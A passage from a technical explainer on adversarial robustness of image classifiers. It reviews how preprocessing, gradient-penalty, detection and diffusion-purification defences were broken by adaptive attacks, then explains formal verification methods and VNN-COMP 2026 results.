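A preprocessor is a function g that alters the image before classification. The system's prediction becomes f(g(x)), and the classifier f is unchanged. For example, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and quantisation rounds every value to one of a few levels. Both are much faster than running the network, but they remove some detail that the classifier could have used.

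Rounding brightness values removes less of an attacker's change than it seems to. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 of the 255 brightness steps apart. If an attacker raises every value by 8 steps, roughly four in five still round to the same level, but the rest round to the next level, 36 steps higher, so the average still rises by about 8 steps. An attack works by adding up many small shifts in chosen directions, so much of its effect can survive the rounding.

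In 2018, Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression and quantisation, and the strongest kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced that accuracy to 0% with the smallest perturbations that Guo and colleagues had considered.

The attack had to get around one obstacle. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows the gradient of the loss through g has no direction to take. But g(x) is close to x. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real preprocessor to compute the loss, then calculated the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged:

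gradient of L(g(x), y) with respect to x ≈ gradient of L at the point g(x).

They call this trick backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Random preprocessors require a different attack. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image before classification. An attack designed for one random choice of size and padding often fails on the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many such choices at every step of their attack, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This reduced accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack Xie and colleagues had tried. Xie and colleagues had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

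### Gradient masking

In these cases the adversarial examples were still in the perturbation set, and the defence had only hidden the gradient that leads to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen because an operation has no useful gradient, because random draws change the gradient from one run to the next, or because the defence runs a network many times in a row, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back to the image. PixelDefend, which uses a generative network to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, has the last problem. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255 and thought an attack through the whole system impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the long calculation and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

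Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. An attack that uses only the network's outputs succeeds more often than one that uses its gradients.
3. Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

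Each sign means that an attacker with an advantage did no better than one without it, which suggests that the attacker's search has failed. The Universal Adversarial Augmenter's results on CIFAR-100 show the first sign, because accuracy was lower under FGSM than under PGD. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found the third sign in a paper on generative classifiers, where attacks on MNIST digits with a radius of 0.5 failed to bring accuracy to zero. At that radius an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so a working attack would have brought accuracy close to zero.

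A defence can still mask its gradient without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the signs may not cover every case.

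### Gradient penalties and defensive distillation

A gradient penalty changes only the training loss. Write g₁, …, gₙ for the slopes of the loss with respect to the input values. A simple version minimises

L(x, y) + λ(g₁² + … + gₙ²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning comes from the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, in which the worst change within an ℓ∞ radius ε raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Smaller slopes should therefore mean less damage. The finished network takes no longer to run than any other, but training is slower because the program has to compute how the slopes themselves depend on the weights.

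The gradient penalty applies only at the training image, so the loss may still rise steeply a short distance away. A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming very confident, without becoming more robust. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss is (1 − p) times the slope of the margin, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When p reaches 0.99, the loss is only a hundredth as steep as the margin, so an attacker who follows the margin instead of the loss can still find a steep slope.

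A related method, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, trains the slopes to look like a natural image. On RobustBench its clean accuracy is 93.79% and its robust accuracy is 0.26%, so it is hardly more robust than a standard network. Penalties based on more than a single point have done much better. Curvature regularisation, which penalises changes in the slopes between the image and a nearby point, has 83.11% clean and 38.50% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18. Local linearisation searches the perturbation set for the place where the loss departs most from a straight line, and penalises that departure. With a larger network, it reaches 86.28% clean and 52.84% robust accuracy, close to TRADES. However, the search makes both the computation it needs and its results similar to those of adversarial training.

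Defensive distillation also leaves the running time unchanged. Papernot and colleagues, who proposed it, trained one network and used its class probabilities as the labels for a second. When training each network, they divided its scores by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They deployed the second network with T = 1.

Suppose that T is 100 and that the second network learns to assign 98% probability to the correct one of two classes. The scores divided by 100 must then differ by about 4, so the scores differ by about 400. At T = 1, the other class has a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, so a standard attack cannot make progress. As with the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein examined, dividing the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any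 prediction. Carlini and Wagner defeated the method in 2017 with attacks that work on the scores directly.

### Detecting suspect inputs

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged. It computes a statistic of each input and rejects the input if the value passes a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more attacks but also more ordinary images.

Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. It adds random noise to the image many times and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. One version runs the network on thousands of noisy copies for each prediction. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

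Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the statistic is a sum of two parts. One is large when noise easily changes the prediction, and the other is large when the network is unusually confident. Standard attacks are detectable through one part or the other. PGD keeps raising the loss until the network is extremely confident in its prediction, whereas attacks that minimise the change to the image stop beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction.

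So they altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks, or 10% when it combined ten sources of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images. Roth and colleagues had already tested their detector against an attack that averaged over the noise, but that attack mostly failed because it maximised the wrong quantity.

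### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading conference, that lacked certificates and claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The two that held up, including Mądry and colleagues' method, both used adversarial training.

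Gradient masking can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own. The attack used to generate the training images followed a poor gradient, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

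By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for the specific defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. They had chosen the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail. But almost all of the 13 papers had included an adaptive attack, so including one did not guarantee that a defence was robust. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking whether it suited the new one.

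One of the 13 defences was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant to destroy the gradient. A change of less than 0.1% of the brightness range can change which values are kept, which makes the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and found adversarial examples only by luck, because each gradient was valid only in a tiny region. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training.

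Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. They attacked the whole system, including any preprocessor, and looked for the one or two components that the defence depended on. They also checked that increasing the attack's objective brought the image closer to being misclassified, and they tried attacks without gradients if the gradients were unreliable. No single method would have worked on all 13 defences, so they concluded that such evaluations can't be automated.

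RobustBench provides further evidence for that view, because its automatic test, AutoAttack, has sometimes missed many successful attacks. AutoAttack left another k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, and a longer search that restarted Square Attack 30 times reduced this to 7.40%. The leaderboard also lists defences added to adversarially trained networks, including MeanSparse, which filters the network's internal values, and Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block that solves a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

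| Defence added to the network | Original network | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable Neural ODE, on a 2021 network | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The correction of about two points for the top MeanSparse entry is small compared with the collapses of 2018 and 2020, and the network remains one of the most robust on the list, but its robustness comes from adversarial training. In all three cases the added defence seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack the network scored lower than it had without the defence.

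### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion models revived the idea of cleaning the input. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α is a number a little below 1.
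2. Run a diffusion model's denoiser from this noise level back to zero, for example in 100 steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

Neither network has to train on adversarial examples. With α = 0.9 and pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the largest change an attacker can make at 8/255 shrinks to 0.06, so the noise should hide the attack. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only become more alike as the noise increases. Too much noise also destroys the image's content, so the developer has to choose a level that hides the attack but preserves the content.

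Purification is slow at prediction time because every image needs many runs of a large network. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls the usual methods impractical for real-time use and offers a one-step version that takes about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image. Purification also reduces clean accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) measured 90.49% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for a standard classifier.

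Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure was more robust than the best adversarial training of the time. Their attack needed the gradient through all the denoising steps, which takes more memory to compute than a graphics processor usually has. They therefore reconstructed the gradient with the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but loses accuracy in practice. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the denoising with a shorter version whose gradient fits in memory, and averaged over the random noise. *ADBM* obtained the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found and corrected errors in earlier implementations of this technique. They also purified each attacked image ten times instead of once.

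The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The later tests used samples of 256 or 512 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Test | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint method | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, shortened denoising | 46.84 |
| *ADBM*, full gradient | 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten purifications correct | 39.45 |
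| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications correct | 17.19 |

Other purifiers lost more accuracy. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%, but standard software does not calculate the gradient through that guidance unless the evaluator requests it. Kassis and colleagues used the correct gradient and measured 25.78% accuracy under a majority vote across purified copies, and 2.73% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

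They also attacked DiffPure with smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. They limited these changes by a measure of visual similarity, so the changes can exceed 8/255. Even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, accuracy was only about 3%. This undermines one of the main arguments for purification, that it should handle unanticipated kinds of attack, although it does not refute a claim about the 8/255 perturbation set.

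The denoiser is also a neural network, and an attacker can search for images on which it fails. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random noise in advance and concluded that purifiers' robustness comes mainly from randomness and that they have little ability to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purification rarely restores the network's response to the original image. It also explains why BPDA works well on JPEG compression but poorly on diffusion. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, so BPDA gets a bad gradient by treating it as if it left them unchanged. Designers who tested only with BPDA therefore overestimated their defences.

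One reply from supporters of purification concerns the scoring. Suppose that a network misclassifies an attacked image after 20% of purifications. The image passes a single test 80% of the time and ten tests in a row only 11% of the time, but a majority vote over ten tests is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) defend the strict count because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Repeated submission is realistic against a spam filter but less so against a system that blocks a user after a few failures. A majority vote is a fairer test of what purification could achieve, but it multiplies the already heavy computation, and the 39.45% in the table is still far below the best adversarial training.

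The attacks also take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two data-centre processors for two days to attack a diffusion purifier on 64 images, and estimated the purifier's worst-case robustness at 14.1%. Athalye and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

The most constructive response is to build better purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the denoiser on adversarial examples, which gives up the advantage of not needing them. *FlowPure* (2025) presents a new purifier but reports that no method it tested, including its own, is practically viable against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Researchers are still proposing diffusion purifiers, for example in *TARO* (2026). Because earlier defences failed under stronger tests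 than those first reported, other researchers should attack each new method before anyone relies on its reported accuracy.

### Why failed tests made proofs attractive

Athalye and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders have unequal tasks. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, including those nobody has invented yet. A failed attack cannot show this, however well designed. DiffPure's measured accuracy fell by more than 20 points within about a year of its publication, although the system had not changed.

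A proof of local robustness covers every image in the perturbation set, so a later attack cannot overturn it if the proof and the software that produced it are correct. RobustBench includes one network from 2020 that was trained to make such proofs possible. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and its proven accuracy is 32.24%, so better attacks could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

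## How verification proves robustness without changing the network

A verifier tries to prove that a finished network's margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a function that most of the networks in this field apply between their layers. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(v) = the larger of v and 0.

Nearly everything else in such a network is a weighted sum. If the sign of each ReLU's input were fixed, the margin would be a linear function of the network's input, and its smallest value would be easy to find. But changing the network's input can flip these signs, and verification methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

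### Queries and their outcomes

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. For local robustness, the set is B(x, ε) and the requirement is that the correct class scores higher than every other class. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, 42 score differences must all stay positive.

The verifier proves the requirement if it finds a positive lower bound on the margin, and refutes it if it finds a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Otherwise the bounds are too loose or time runs out, and the query stays undecided, which is not evidence that the network is weak.

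A network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose its margin is

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.5), the two ReLUs receive 1.5 and 0.5, so z = 1 and the prediction is correct. The perturbation set contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of (1, 0.5) by at most ε.

This network is small enough to solve by hand. Near the input, both ReLUs are active and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is zero when x₂ is zero. If x₂ exceeds x₁, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which stays well above zero. The network is therefore robust for every ε below 0.5, its true radius at this input. At ε = 0.6, the point (1, −0.1) is a counterexample, with a margin of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

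### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network, one layer at a time. For the example:

1. x₁ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x₂ lies between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is therefore at least 1.5 − 2ε, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5 + 2ε.
3. A larger input never gives a ReLU a smaller output, so the same limits hold after the ReLUs.
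4. The margin is at least (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε.

This proves robustness only for ε below 0.25, half of the true radius. At ε = 0.3 the bound is −0.2, so the query stays undecided even though the network is robust. The bound is too low because it combines x₁ = 0.7 in the sum with x₁ = 1.3 in the difference, and no single input has both values. In a deep network these errors build up across layers, so intervals usually prove little about networks with ordinary training. However, they take only about twice as much computation as a normal prediction, which makes them practical as a training loss.

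### Linear bounds and CROWN

Linear bounds keep track of how each value depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU receives a number v between l and u. If l is at least zero, the output is exactly v, and if u is at most zero, the output is exactly zero. The ReLU is then stable. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

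The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU raises the margin and with its upper line if the ReLU lowers it. Repeating this for every layer leaves a weighted sum of the inputs, whose smallest value over the perturbation set is easy to calculate. Fast-Lin, an early version, gave both lines the same slope. CROWN, from 2018, chooses the lower line's slope, α, separately for each ReLU, which gives tighter bounds.

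In the example at ε = 0.3, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, so its ReLU is stable. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so its ReLU is unstable. That ReLU lowers the margin, which calls for the upper line:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1.1(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)/1.2.

Substituting this into the margin gives

z ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. Linear bounds therefore prove robustness at ε = 0.3, where interval bounds did not. For larger ε, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1.25 − 3ε, so linear bounds prove robustness up to about ε = 0.417. This is still less than the true radius, because the upper line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its two ends.

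No better line exists for this ReLU, so any further improvement has to come from something other than the choice of line. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of real networks. They calculated the best possible bounds of this kind, which enclose each layer's ReLUs separately, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, but the bounds were only slightly better than those of a fast approximate method. The smallest radii at which PGD found adversarial examples were consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radii proved safe. PGD may have missed closer examples, which could explain part of that gap, but the best bounds also fell short of the exact answers where these were available.

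### Exact encodings

An exact verifier describes the ReLUs without approximation. Mixed-integer programming does this with a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, for every unstable ReLU. Write v for x₁ − x₂ and h for its ReLU. At ε = 0.3 the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ 1.1d, h ≤ v + 0.1(1 − d).

If d = 1, the constraints force h to equal v. If d = 0, they force h to be zero and v to be zero or less. A general-purpose solver then finds the exact minimum of x₁ + x₂ − h over all permitted inputs and both values of d, which is 0.4. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the upper line from CROWN and the answer would fall back to 0.35.

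Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving problems with linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. When the output isn't what the ReLU would give for that input, Reluplex adjusts one of the two. If the same ReLU needs repeated adjustment, Reluplex considers its active and inactive states as separate cases.

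These methods were slow on all but small networks. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input to a network with 300 neurons. Mixed-integer programming could handle medium-sized networks, but it was fast only on those trained so that their robustness could be proved, and much slower on ordinarily trained ones.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

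A network with 40 unstable ReLUs has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, more than a trillion. Probably no exact method is fast in every case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, and that a fast method for deciding whether one exists would lead to fast methods for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

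Checking is simple once the state of every ReLU is given. The network then becomes a weighted sum with linear conditions on the input, and standard methods quickly find a counterexample with those states if one exists.

For the other part, it is enough to turn a problem already known to be NP-complete into a verification query. In 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of several variables so that a list of conditions all hold, for example "A or not B or C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

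ReLU(B − A − C)

is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up one such term for every condition. The inputs may also take values such as 0.5, so the network adds the term A − ReLU(2A − 1) for variable A, and a similar one for each of the others. Between 0 and 1, this term is zero only at the two ends. The total is therefore zero exactly when the inputs are a valid solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach zero would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

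NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many queries are much easier. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100.

### Branch and bound

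Branch and bound combines cheap linear bounds with an exact search. A typical verifier works as follows:

1. Run an attack such as PGD. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two branches, one in which the ReLU's input is positive or zero and one in which it is negative.
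4. Calculate a new bound for each branch. Discard the branches with a positive bound and split the others again.
5. Stop when no branches are left, when a counterexample turns up or when the time runs out.

Splitting helps because the chosen ReLU no longer has to be approximated. In the example at ε = 0.3, the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is positive or zero, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is negative, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at this ε. The same split proves robustness for every ε below 0.5, including 0.45, where linear bounds alone give a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin.

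The bound of 0.9 does not account for the condition that x₂ must be larger than x₁ in that branch. Adding this condition raises the bound to 1.4. The β-CROWN method includes such conditions when calculating the linear bounds, which often lets a verifier discard a branch without splitting it further.

A verifier can also split the input set. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 1, interval bounds alone prove a margin of at least 0.1 in each half at ε = 0.3. This works well for networks with few inputs. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

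If the search continues until every ReLU has a fixed state, the margin in each branch is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its minimum can be calculated exactly. Branch and bound is then complete, but the number of branches can double with each unstable ReLU. In practice, the method's success depends on discarding most branches early.

### A better proof, an easier network or a more robust one

The verified radius can increase because the verifier has improved or because the network has become easier to analyse or more robust. The table shows these possibilities for the input (1, 0.5). Each entry is the radius below which the method succeeds.

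| Margin | True radius | Intervals | Linear bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| 2·ReLU(x₂) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

For the original margin, using branch and bound instead of intervals doubles the proved radius. The network's predictions stay the same, and an attacker can still succeed at ε = 0.6.

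Rewriting the margin as 2·ReLU(x₂) also leaves the true radius at 0.5. The two formulas agree wherever x₂ lies between 0 and x₁. The new formula has only one ReLU, which depends on one input, so the interval bounds are exact and prove robustness over the whole radius.

Conversely, ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing the function it computes. VNN-COMP 2026 included 120 queries on the modified networks and their originals. Two tools solved all 120, but PyRAT, which finished third overall, solved only 94.

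Adding 0.4 to the original margin changes the predictions. The margin now stays positive until x₂ falls to −0.2, so the true radius rises to 0.7. Suppose, however, that the point (1, −0.1) belongs to the other class. The original margin there is −0.2, which classifies the point correctly, but the new margin is 0.2, which misclassifies it. The same happens to other-class points near this input with x₂ between −0.2 and 0. Enlarging the safe region around one class can therefore reduce accuracy on another.

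When certified accuracy rises, a strong attack can help show why. If the attack succeeds as often as before, the improvement probably comes from a better proof or from a network that is easier to analyse.

### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gets ten points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and nothing for an undecided query, and it loses 150 points for each incorrect result. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total, and each benchmark contributed up to 100 points to the final score.

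The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It scored 2,344 out of 2,400 and solved about 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had won every year from 2021 to 2025. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6 points and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. In the previous competition, NeuralSAT finished second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

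SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD and then calculates linear bounds without branching, so its results suggest how much the search adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Attacks and linear bounds are enough for many queries, but most proofs needed more than linear bounds. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

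The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. Where the limits varied, it gives the average time allowed per query.

| Benchmark | Weights | Time per query | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
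| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each and advise aircraft on turns. When researchers first tried to verify them, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

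The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. All 18 queries on VGG-16, the largest network, ended in proofs, but some of those queries allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries undecided at a radius of 1/255. Several image benchmarks exclude the queries that simple linear bounds could solve, so these percentages are not estimates of certified accuracy.

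On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and received full marks. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed images for which a strong PGD attack succeeded. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so this result needs confirmation.

Strong tools also made errors. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on one benchmark of sentence classifiers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, can report a property as proved although its designer describes those results as unsound. A sound method can still give wrong results if the software implements it incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that can be checked separately.

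### The benchmark of hard certified networks

One new benchmark in 2026 uses six image classifiers that Kaulen had trained to be easy to verify. Three are wider versions of the other three. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries undecided, or about 5%.

The wide CIFAR-10 network had the largest share of undecided images, 14.33%, at a radius of 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 85.37% and its certified accuracy was 60.28%. The narrower version had 83.54% clean accuracy, 66.04% certified accuracy and 6.58% of images undecided. The true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide network and from 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrow one. The narrow network has the higher guaranteed accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

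For the competition, Kaulen chose ten queries of varying difficulty per network, including three that had exceeded the 1,000-second limit. With an average of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. Networks trained for provability therefore still need a powerful verifier, at least if they are also meant to be accurate.

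### Certified robustness across training seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) examined how much the seed affects verification. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with a dataset for recognising frost in images of Mars.

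At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness on an average of 54.3% of the MNIST images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The standard deviation of the networks' clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation of the share of images proved robust ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

The MNIST results vary so much between seeds partly because of the chosen radius. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A seed that increases the provable radii by 0.001, or about a seventh, can therefore raise the certified share by about 30 points. The differences between seeds would look smaller if the researchers compared typical provable radii instead.

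Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The papers' largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The MNIST variation was clearly larger than any of these gains. The evidence was weaker for the Mars networks, where the variation was not significantly larger than the biggest gain.

The comparison gives a good reason to train several networks before claiming that one method is better than another, but it does not show that the published gains are due to chance. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas methods for certified robustness train networks to be easier to verify, and their results might vary less. The study also cannot separate differences in true robustness from differences in how easy the networks are to analyse, because an undecided image counts as uncertified whether or not the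 network is robust on it.

A developer might train ten networks and deploy the one with the most proofs. Its proofs would still be valid, but its certified accuracy on new images might be lower. When Le and Cao split their test images into two halves, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars networks, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Each half contained only 50 images, so chance could explain much of the weak agreement.

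### Chosen inputs and a chosen radius

Each robustness proof applies to one input and one perturbation set, so in the two-input example, a proof at ε = 0.45 does not guarantee robustness at ε = 0.6.

A certified accuracy of 66% is an estimate of how often proofs will succeed on similar new images, not a guarantee for any particular one. A system could run the verifier on each new input, but VNN-COMP's time limits of 100 seconds or more would be too long for many uses. The correct label of a new input is also unknown, so even if a proof establishes that small changes won't alter the prediction, the prediction may be wrong.

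### Proofs in floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, which can invalidate a proof. In the two-input example with ε = 0.49999999, the smallest exact margin is 0.00000002, so a proof in real arithmetic succeeds. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps only about seven significant digits, so at the point (1, 0.00000001) a computer rounds both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to 1. The computed margin is then zero, and the network no longer separates the classes.

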